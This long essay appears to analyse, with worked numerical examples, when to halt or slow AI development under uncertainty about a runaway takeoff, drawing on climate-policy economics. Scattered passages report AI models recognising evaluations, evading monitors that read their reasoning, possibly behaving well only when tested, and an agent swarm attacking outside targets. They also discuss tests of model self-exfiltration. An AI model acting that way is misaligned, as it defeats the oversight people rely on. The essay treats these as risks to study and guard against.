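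The second theorem addresses the risk that a regulator will announce a policy and later want to abandon it, which a company could foresee and exploit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have a reason to replace. The policy therefore doesn't depend on the regulator keeping a promise it may later regret.

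Slowing down keeps the option to stop at a safer level. Suppose news about the danger of large systems will arrive next year whatever a company does now. If the news is bad, a company that has already scaled up fully is stuck with a large and dangerous system, while one that went slowly can keep its system small. If the news is good, the slower company has lost a year of benefits.

A slowdown can also be the best policy in the running example. Suppose that a halt stops all evidence, and that developing at half speed has three effects: it costs 2 in the first period, it halves the closing probability, and it leaves an 80% chance that the evidence arrives. If no evidence arrives, developers carry on, at an expected cost of 10. The total expected cost is

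2 + 0.8 × (0.8 + 4.6h) + 0.2 × 10 = 4.64 + 3.68h.

When h is 0.9, the loss is 7.95 at half speed, 9.08 at full speed and 12 for a halt. When h is 0.5, the loss is 6.48 at half speed and 5.4 at full speed. With these numbers, a slowdown is the best choice if h is above about 0.70. Its advantage depends on the assumption that half speed still yields most of the evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them. For a runaway takeoff, enforcement is the main difficulty. A company in their model can always stop expanding its technology, though it can't shrink it, so the model excludes the possibility that h represents, in which people try to stop and fail.

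### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of AI's long-term risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." They propose a policy that lets developers learn this way but limits how much they ship at first.

A developer in their model can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal harm, but exposes more people to it. Left alone, developers run tests that are too large, or skip testing, because they ignore most of the harm to others and expect less harm than the rest of society does.

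Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax economists usually recommend in such cases, equal to the harm a company does to others, fails here. If the regulator charges for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. If the regulator charges in advance, the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

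The recommended policy has two stages. If the uncertainty about harm is low, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it permits only a test with a capped number of users, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. The regulator relies on its own estimate of the risk, so it doesn't need to know what developers believe. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible result for society.

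Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to produce information about risks before a wider release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) likewise prefers small experiments to a pause, as long as the experiments happen while people can still limit the damage.

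The two-stage policy depends on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Testing then has no role, and the regulator should follow the one-time rule of allowing a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Gans's irreversible case is less restrictive, because the planner is stuck only with the share already adopted and can learn from it before adopting the rest.

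A test before release also comes too late for some of a takeoff's dangers. AI systems would speed up AI research inside the companies that build them, whether or not they were released to the public. Testing can itself do harm, as in the incident Amodei described, where a swarm of agents attacked outside targets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that developers need to stop before they train dangerous systems. It argues that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

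But if nobody can predict when capabilities become dangerous, it will also be hard to show that resuming is safe, so the halt could become permanent.

### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

Most of the harms in these models are observable and leave society able to respond. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks as examples, and Gans is mainly concerned with the same kind of harm. Both papers note that extinction may need a different treatment.

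Under Gans's formulas, if the damage is 100 times the benefit instead of four times, a planner who will learn nothing should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 1%. Learning from adoption raises that limit to 1.9% if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, the planner should adopt at least partially when the probability is below about 1.2%. However large the damage, learning never quite doubles the acceptable probability in the reversible case. The knowledge would be worth more over more than two periods, because safe AI would bring benefits in each of them. But someone who thinks a catastrophe would be very large and is fairly likely can't rely on learning by doing to justify the risk.

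The problem is worse if the catastrophe itself is the only evidence of a runaway state. Suppose that in this state there is a 50% chance that catastrophe strikes in the first period. If developers carry on and nothing happens, the probability of a runaway state falls from 10% to 5.3%. Developers who would have carried on at 10% will also carry on at 5.3%. The expected loss is 5 in each of the two periods, the same total of 10 as with no evidence at all. The total is unchanged because getting through the first period safely gives developers no reason to halt, and a catastrophe reveals the runaway state too late to prevent the loss.

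Quiet periods can also be weak evidence against a runaway state. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the example of a hazard rate of 1% a month, or an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. Developers in a runaway state with that hazard rate would still have an 89% chance of a year without a catastrophe. Someone who initially put the chance of a runaway state at 10% should therefore still put it at about 9% after such a year.

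The value of a quiet period as evidence also depends on when the last risky step was taken. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a decision-maker who may have passed a tipping point without noticing. Beyond it, a catastrophe becomes possible at any time. They compare two histories that end at the same level of pollution. Survival is good evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead if pollution rose long ago and then stayed flat, but almost no evidence if it rose sharply just before the present.

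For AI, suppose there is a 10% chance that the latest model has passed such a point, and that catastrophe would then follow after a year on average. One month without a catastrophe lowers that probability to 9.3%, and two years lower it to 1.5%. A developer who releases a more capable model every few months never gets two years of evidence about the latest one. Long experience with an old model gives much less reassurance about its successor than about the old model itself.

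Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is a fair judgement about harms that would have appeared by now, but the lack of significant harm so far is weaker evidence about a catastrophe that only a more capable system could cause.

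In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo explain how such reasoning can go wrong through "weak optimism", in which a developer becomes just hopeful enough to continue at each step, while a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They think this is natural when harms are rare and extreme, since every period without a disaster adds a little confidence. A hard limit on development protects against it because the limit stays the same however confident the developer becomes. A tax may not, since a sufficiently hopeful developer will pay it and continue.

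The running example also fixes the chance of a runaway state at 10% whatever developers do, although further development could itself start a takeoff. Suppose a halt prevents the danger but yields no evidence, so it costs 12. When h is 0.5, carrying on and watching costs 54 times the probability of a runaway state, so it is worse than a halt if development raises that probability above 22%. When h is 1, the threshold is 12%. The claim that carrying on is better at every h therefore holds only if development mostly reveals an existing danger.

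### What developers could learn during a halt

Stopping can produce evidence about steps people have already taken. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a catastrophe that begins when something such as temperature passes an unknown threshold, but becomes visible only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice, who may have time to turn back between the first crack and the moment the ice gives way. If the skater stops and the ice holds, the danger from the distance already covered falls.

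In the model, the best policy can be to stop or even retreat, then later resume and go further than before. This resembles halting first, and it shows that a halt can yield evidence without new development. This policy can be best when retreating would substantially reduce the damage from a catastrophe that may already be under way. When retreating would achieve little, a higher chance that the catastrophe has begun makes the planner less cautious, because the planner does better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Similarly, for someone who thinks people have already lost the ability to stop AI, a halt would have only downsides.

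For AI, standing still means keeping existing models running without building more capable ones. This isn't completely safe, because a deployed model able to cause a catastrophe could still do so during a halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world as a distinct risk, which accumulates with every month of use.

A halt would give researchers time to answer several questions that matter for the decision. They could measure how much existing models speed up AI research by giving comparable teams different generations of models and timing their work. The results would help replace the self-reported productivity figures in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and show whether the return to each added point of capability is rising. Researchers could also estimate h more directly by running shutdown drills and testing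 whether existing models can copy themselves out of an isolated network. If the safeguards failed in such a test, that would be strong evidence of danger, but if they held, the evidence of safety would be weaker, because more capable models might still defeat them.

Other questions are harder to answer without further development. Researchers could let an older model oversee a newer one and see whether the oversight gets worse as the gap between them grows, but they would have to extrapolate to models that nobody has built, and a new capability could break the trend. It would also be hard to measure whether better algorithms are becoming harder to find without looking for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms if a halt limited only computing power, so this research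 could undermine the halt it was meant to inform.

How much people can learn during a halt therefore depends on what they fear. If they fear that a takeoff is already under way with existing models, studying those models should help a great deal. With a 75% chance of getting the evidence during a halt, halting first is better in the running example when h is above 0.63. If they fear what the next generation will do, studying existing models may give them only a 25% chance of a clear answer. With that chance, halting first is never better in the example, unless building the next generation would itself make a runaway state more likely.

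## Whether the evidence would come in time

If AI development continues, evidence about takeoff helps only if people can still act on it. They have to notice it, agree on what it means and make developers stop, all before they lose the ability to halt. The first International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led in 2025, called the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to reduce the risk.

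### The time budget

A simple budget shows how likely the second mistake is. It starts when takeoff starts:

Time left = length of takeoff − time until the signs are clear − time to decide − time to enforce a halt.

If the result is negative, the halt comes too late.

One estimate of the first term, about a year and a half, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same takeoff would take about 18 months (12/0.65). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also uses 18 months at full speed, in a model calibrated to one of the group's worked examples.

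The other three terms are assumptions, in months:

| | Fast response | Middle case | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Until the signs are clear | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| To decide | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| To enforce a halt | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Time left | 10 | 3 | −6 |
| Closing probability h, if takeoff lasts 6 to 30 months | 8% | 37.5% | 75% |

The three-month margin in the middle case depends on knowing the length of a takeoff more precisely than anyone does. The last row is for a takeoff that is equally likely to last any length of time from 6 to 30 months, after which people can no longer halt AI development. The closing probability is then the chance that takeoff is shorter than the whole response. A 15-month response would come too late in 37.5% of cases, even though the average takeoff lasts 18 months.

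In the running example with perfect evidence, carrying on and watching has an expected cost of 1.57 if the response is fast, 4.25 in the middle case and 7.70 if it is slow. Halting first costs 4.8, so it is better only if the response is slow. The two policies have equal expected costs at a response time of about 16 months. These figures assume the first-period halt costs 4 however long it lasts, but making that cost proportional to the response time would not change which policy is better in any of the three cases.

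Progress also speeds up during a takeoff. In Gan's model, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing power, and computing power grows as well. If each equal step in capability raises research speed by the same factor, AI makes only about 18% of the total capability gain in the first nine months and about half in the first 15. The other half takes three months. In the middle case, people therefore have to recognise a takeoff when AI has made less than a fifth of the gain, and a three-month delay in enforcing the halt would let it make the whole second half.

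### Takeoff forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved since February. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

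Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. By their calculation, it implies that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

Other methods gave a range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks gave late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on recent data from one company.

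The end of 2027 is just under 13 months away. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of surpassing top experts by then should expect the middle case's 15-month response to be too slow about half the time, even if it started now. But if the signs are already clear, the response needs only the six months for deciding and enforcing, which leaves seven months to spare if takeoff ends in 13. Whether the response comes in time therefore depends largely on whether people accept the evidence they already have.

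The deadline could also come before AI surpasses experts at everything. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. If people could no longer stop development after that, the deadline would be the arrival of the first such researcher.

The opposing view is that progress will stay gradual enough for people to react. Each model would be a little more capable than the last, so early failures would be small, and developers and governments could respond to them one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. Algorithmic progress has depended on growing computing power, which shortages of electricity and capital may limit, and politics and regulation could slow the use of AI. If a takeoff lasted five years, even the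 slow response would leave three years to spare.

A slower takeoff would probably also take longer to recognise, but the case for waiting survives this objection. If the signs became clear only halfway through a five-year takeoff, two years would still remain after the six months that the middle case allows for deciding on and enforcing a halt. The weak point is the premise that progress will be gradual. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

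### When the signs become clear

The past year gives a rough idea of how long recognition takes. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and METR published its estimate about 13 months later. That gap overstates the delay in recognising AI's contribution, since Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Still, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, and METR judged that the models of July 15 may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold only 16 weeks after that date.

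Publication did not settle whether dramatic acceleration has begun. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling, plausibly caused by AI, of the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has.

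Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress would be a stronger sign of feedback than it sounds. Progress comes from computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, labor would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

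That report matters for the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which assumed a fourfold productivity gain and found a return below the 15% per point that takeoff requires. If productivity has since risen from four times the old level to 12, the recent return has been above that threshold unless the models now used inside Anthropic score at least eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The two figures come from different self-reports, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a takeoff, but it does show how quickly the calibration's result could change.

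Outsiders see the strongest models later than developers do. Anthropic's staff were describing models they use internally, while METR's latest capability tests cover public ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. If internal models are four months ahead and a government watches only public ones, the middle-case response takes 19 months instead of 15, and h rises from 37.5% to 54%. That increase is enough to make halting first the better policy in the running example with perfect evidence.

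Infrequent reviews have the same effect. If signs are equally likely to appear at any time, a yearly review adds an average delay of six months, which would raise h to about 62%. A monthly review adds two weeks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and think outsiders inferring it from indirect signals will be far less reliable than the laboratories.

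Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast algorithms are improving inside laboratories, how research spending is split among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could publish these figures without slowing development.

### How much to trust reassuring evidence

Evidence that arrives in time can still be wrong. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

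The last point concerns the hit rate, the share of runaway cases in which the alarm sounds. If the same tests would have reassured Anthropic about a dangerous model, passing them should lower the probability of danger only slightly. The reassurance is also short-lived, because it depends on limits that the next model may not have. METR's staff based their light review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the review is better evidence about the quality of the company's argument than about the models.

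Models that recognise tests lower the hit rate further, since a misaligned model could behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026, records more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic likewise says its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This makes good test results less informative, though it doesn't show that the models are hiding dangerous aims.

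Suppose test recognition halves the hit rate of the imperfect alarm in the running example, from 80% to 40%, while false alarms stay at 20%. If the initial chance of a runaway state is 10%, halting first is never the better policy, because the alarm would miss most of the cases the halt was meant to prepare for. If the initial chance is 20%, a silent alarm would lower it only to 16%, well above the 8% at which staying halted is worthwhile. Developers who had halted would stay halted whether or not the alarm sounded, at a cost of 12, which is better than carrying on if h is above about 0.22. Poor tests therefore make the initial estimate of danger more important, and they can leave developers without evidence that would end a halt meant to be temporary.

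Secrecy has a mixed effect. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence, so the company's hit rate may be much better than the public's. A government that cannot see the evidence will take longer to be convinced, which delays the decision and raises h.

### Deciding and enforcing

The record so far suggests that three months is optimistic for a US government decision. Amodei and employees of frontier companies had made appeals since July, but by early December these had led to more detailed proposals and no federal limit on the pace of development.

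Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding a catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends persuading the companies to act without the government, or seeking a law or executive order in California, and recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause only in case of an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If the government won't act without such an incident, the date of its decision isn't fixed, and the incident might itself be the catastrophe that the pause was meant to prevent.

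Governments can shorten this step by deciding in advance what they will do. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The International AI Safety Report describes some frameworks that tie precautions to new evidence of risk, and others that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Under the second kind, developers have to wait when the evidence is unclear.

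Enforcement might be quick. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the US government could already require companies to pace development, with little setup time. For a temporary pause, it could make them use all their computing power to serve customers. However, preparation would make later measures more effective and less costly.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes one form of preparation. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it improves AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The classification will be difficult, since some safety research also makes models more capable. But companies can build the system before anyone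 agrees that a takeoff has begun. If having it in place cut the time needed for enforcement from three months to one, h in the middle case would fall from 37.5% to 29% without any halt in development.

### The waits that developers have chosen

In November, Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

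The delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by far less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to make later ones more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait in this way, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time each measure would gain, and shows how h would change if every possible end of the takeoff came later by that amount. It assumes the middle-case response time of 15 months.

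| Measure | Estimated delay | Closing probability h |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.5% |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 37% |
| 14-day hold throughout takeoff | About 4 weeks | 34% |
| 60- to 90-day hold throughout takeoff | 3.5–5 months | 17–23% |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | 0% |

The estimates for the two holds refer to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Full automation of AI research would come only about two weeks later with the shorter hold and two months later with the longer one. The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that every takeoff would have lasted at least six months without the cap.

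In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day hold would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Because they use the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, their results are more a check on the calculation than independent evidence. They say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the holds would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

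Critics want much longer waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day hold to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

A hold also gives evaluators time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Fourteen days is enough to run many automated tests, but METR's investigation took 11 weeks, which is about the middle of Amodei's proposed range. METR published its judgement about July 15's models 16 weeks after that date, which is longer than even a 90-day hold. Evaluators could work faster if they were already inside the company when training ended.

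Slower development lowers h only if it delays the evidence less than it delays the takeoff. If a measure delays both the end of the takeoff and the first clear signs by four months, the time left after those signs appear is unchanged. The longer hold avoids some of this problem, because evaluators can test a finished model while researchers wait to use it. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones the model itself, along with anything people could learn only by testing it.

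## When halting and carrying on are both irreversible

So far in the running example, halting has been the flexible choice because developers who stop can always start again. But in practice, a halt could also prove permanent. When either choice could be irreversible, the prospect of learning more no longer clearly favors halting. Economists faced the same problem in the 1990s when they tried to work out how fast countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions.

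### One irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher's result about forests is clear because only one of the planner's choices is irreversible. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a short proof for all-or-nothing decisions. Better evidence can add value to the flexible choice but not to the irreversible one, so anyone who would stay flexible when expecting poor evidence would also do so when expecting good evidence.

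The proof fails if the cautious choice has permanent costs too. An electricity company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) weighs these "sunk costs" against "sunk benefits", the permanent damage that early action prevents. An analyst who treats the decision as now or never overlooks the sunk costs, which biases the analysis toward early action, and the sunk benefits, which biases it against early action.

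### How learning can favor less precaution

Epstein also studied choices of degree, such as how much farmland to keep and how much to pave for highways. Here the effect of expecting better evidence depends on how the value of a little more precaution today varies with what the planner will believe once the evidence arrives. If that value is convex, meaning that its average under any two beliefs is at least as high as its value under the belief halfway between them, the prospect of better evidence never calls for less precaution. If it is concave, meaning that the average is never higher, the prospect never calls for more. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the evidence.

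Like the forest, farmland that nobody can restore meets the convex condition, but the condition can fail if people can pay to undo the damage. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, lets a planner restore developed land at a fixed cost per unit, and shows that better evidence may then favor either more development or less. For example, suppose restoring a hectare costs 5, and leaving it developed is equally likely to cause a loss of 3 or 13. A planner who can't learn which expects to lose 8 by leaving the land developed, so pays 5 to restore it. A planner who can learn which restores the land only if the loss would be 13, so the expected cost of development falls from 5 to 4. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty justifies faster emissions cuts. People who carry on with AI development are in a similar position as long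 as a late halt would work.

The prospect of learning can also favor less precaution by making the future look better. In Epstein's savings model, people decide how much to spend before they learn what their investments will earn. They can't invest money they have already spent, so the prospect of learning is a reason to save more in case returns are high. But people who expect to invest more wisely later can also worry less about the future and spend more today. This effect is stronger for people who strongly prefer steady spending. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, likewise find that whether scientific progress calls for earlier prevention depends on people's attitudes to risk. The running example avoids this complication because it compares only average losses.

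### The dispute over climate policy

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the prospect of better climate science does not necessarily justify cutting emissions faster. A number of economists had argued from the forest models that it does, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after its release. But even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. When Ulph and Ulph added learning to an empirical climate model, the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts today under most of the assumptions they tried.

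An action can have permanent effects without taking away a choice that people would later want to make. For example, a country that emits too much greenhouse gas now can usually make up for it by emitting less later. Its past emissions restrict its choices only if it would want to bring its net emissions below zero by removing gas from the air.

Sunk costs weaken the case for early cuts further. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes two conflicting ways of staying flexible. Countries can emit less, in case the damage is severe, or invest less in pollution controls, in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck reports that in an earlier Kolstad model, where pollution never decays, faster learning means lower emissions now if cutting them involves no sunk cost. If the cost is even partly sunk, faster learning can either lower or raise emissions.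 In another study, Kolstad found that temporary cuts were better than permanent ones.

A worked example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how easily the balance can change. A society can end its emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a cost of $2 billion, either now or in ten years. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that damage will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal chances. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of accumulated pollution decays each year.

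Ending emissions now would cost $2 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit analyst would recommend it. But a society that waits would spend the $2 billion only if the damage turned out to be high. On average, waiting saves $1.33 billion and adds $1.24 billion of damage, so it is slightly better. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Added damage from waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
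|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollution decays each year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Damage per ton will be $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| Society can cancel the policy and recover 90% of its cost | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |

Longer-lasting pollution favors acting now, while greater uncertainty about the damage favors waiting. Uncertainty has this effect even though it makes the worst outcome worse, because a society that waits will still act if the damage proves high. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after Bernanke's bad news principle. The last row, where society can recover part of the policy's cost by cancelling it, is the closest to a temporary halt. If society can recover more than about 75% of the cost, it should act at once and cancel later if the damage proves low.

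Other models show that the kind of uncertainty matters as well. Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the environment itself is small, but when it is large enough, they find that countries should curb emissions immediately. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims notes that the sunk cost of policy often matters more than the permanence of the damage, and revisits that finding for a tipping point that policymakers can still avoid. A runaway takeoff is more like such a tipping point than like gradual warming.

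### A defense of the original result

The irreversibility effect may be more robust than these models suggest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point out that Epstein's condition guarantees the effect but isn't necessary for it, so a model can fail the condition, as the global warming model did, and still show the effect. They accept only two exceptions. One requires an oddly shaped benefit function that few economists would use. The other is the savings problem when people care more about steady consumption than about total consumption. They doubt that either matters in practice.

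They also define the effect more broadly, as a move toward whatever first choice leaves the most flexibility. For example, a firm might have to build its factory before it learns the price of its product, but be able to hire workers afterward. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting to learn the price should make the firm build a smaller factory, which is more flexible because the firm can expand by hiring. If they can't, it should make the firm build a larger factory, because that is the more flexible choice.

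The definition helps only if people can say which choice is more flexible. Leaving a forest standing is obviously more flexible than clearing it, but the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether halting is more flexible than carrying on. One side expects carrying on to become irreversible, and the other expects a halt to become irreversible.

The answer can also change over time. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a lake that pollution may permanently damage. They call a period "critical" if controls that are not introduced during it will never be worth introducing later. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, the prospect of learning may favor either choice, because people who have not acted can still use evidence that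 arrives during the delay. In the running example, the first period is critical when h is 1.

Fisher and Hanemann add that a decision is effectively irreversible if reversing it would never be worthwhile, even if it is physically possible. A town could convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but may never have a good reason to. Likewise, a government might have the legal power to halt AI during a takeoff but find that the consequences of halting would be worse than any government would accept.

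### From climate to AI

The table shows how the parts of the climate problem correspond to the choice about AI.

| Climate policy | AI development |
|---|---|
| Gases that stay in the atmosphere | AI systems that nobody can switch off, or dangerous methods that nobody can make secret again |
| Money spent on pollution controls | Forgone progress, including deaths that AI could have prevented |
| Cancelling a policy and recovering part of its cost | Lifting a halt |
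| Better climate science | Better evidence about takeoff |

The comparison is weakest on speed. In Pindyck's original example, waiting ten years to act adds $0.82 billion of damage, a third of the total society could have prevented, so most of the damage is still avoidable after a decade. A takeoff might last only 18 months, and people could suddenly lose the ability to halt it.

The worst case is also much larger for AI, relative to what it takes to prevent it. In Pindyck's example, high damage comes to $3.75 billion, less than twice the cost of preventing it. In the running example, the loss from catastrophe is more than eight times the loss from halting in both periods. Some of the harm from pollution also fades naturally. At 2% a year, half of it disappears in about 35 years, but no comparable process would bring back people who died in an AI catastrophe.

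Companies buy a scrubber at the start, at a price that doesn't depend on how long they use it, but a halt costs more the longer it lasts. If developers can lift the halt promptly, they avoid most of the cost of a long one, as in the last row of Pindyck's table. If they can't, the loss could be far greater than what any society has spent on pollution controls.

### A halt that nobody can lift

Let r be the chance that developers can't resume even though the evidence is reassuring, and let F be the extra loss if that happens. With perfect evidence, the news is reassuring 90% of the time, so the expected costs are:

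Halt first: 4.8 + 0.9rF

Carry on and watch: 0.8 + 9.2h

The possibility of a stuck halt does not change the second line, because developers who carried on will halt only in a runaway state.

Suppose first that the stuck halt ends after the second period. F is then 8, the usual cost of halting in that period. The evidence is worth 7.2 × (1 − r) to people who halted, because they can use it only if they can resume. At h = 0.5, it is worth 4.6 to people who carried on. The quasi-option value of halting is the first amount minus the second. It is 2.6 if developers can always lift the halt, falls to zero when r is about 36%, and is negative above that. This is the ambiguity that Kolstad found. The prospect of learning favors halting only if people who halt can use what they learn better than people who carry on.

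A stuck halt could last much longer than one period. If F is 60, the loss from halting first is 4.8 + 54r. At h = 0.5, the loss from carrying on is 5.4, so carrying on is better when r is above about 1.1%. At h = 1, the loss from carrying on rises to 10, so carrying on is better only when r is above about 9.6%. The table gives the largest r at which halting first is worthwhile.

| Extra loss from a stuck halt (F) | h = 0.5 | h = 0.75 | h = 1 |
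|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.3% | 40% | 72% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 16% | 29% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

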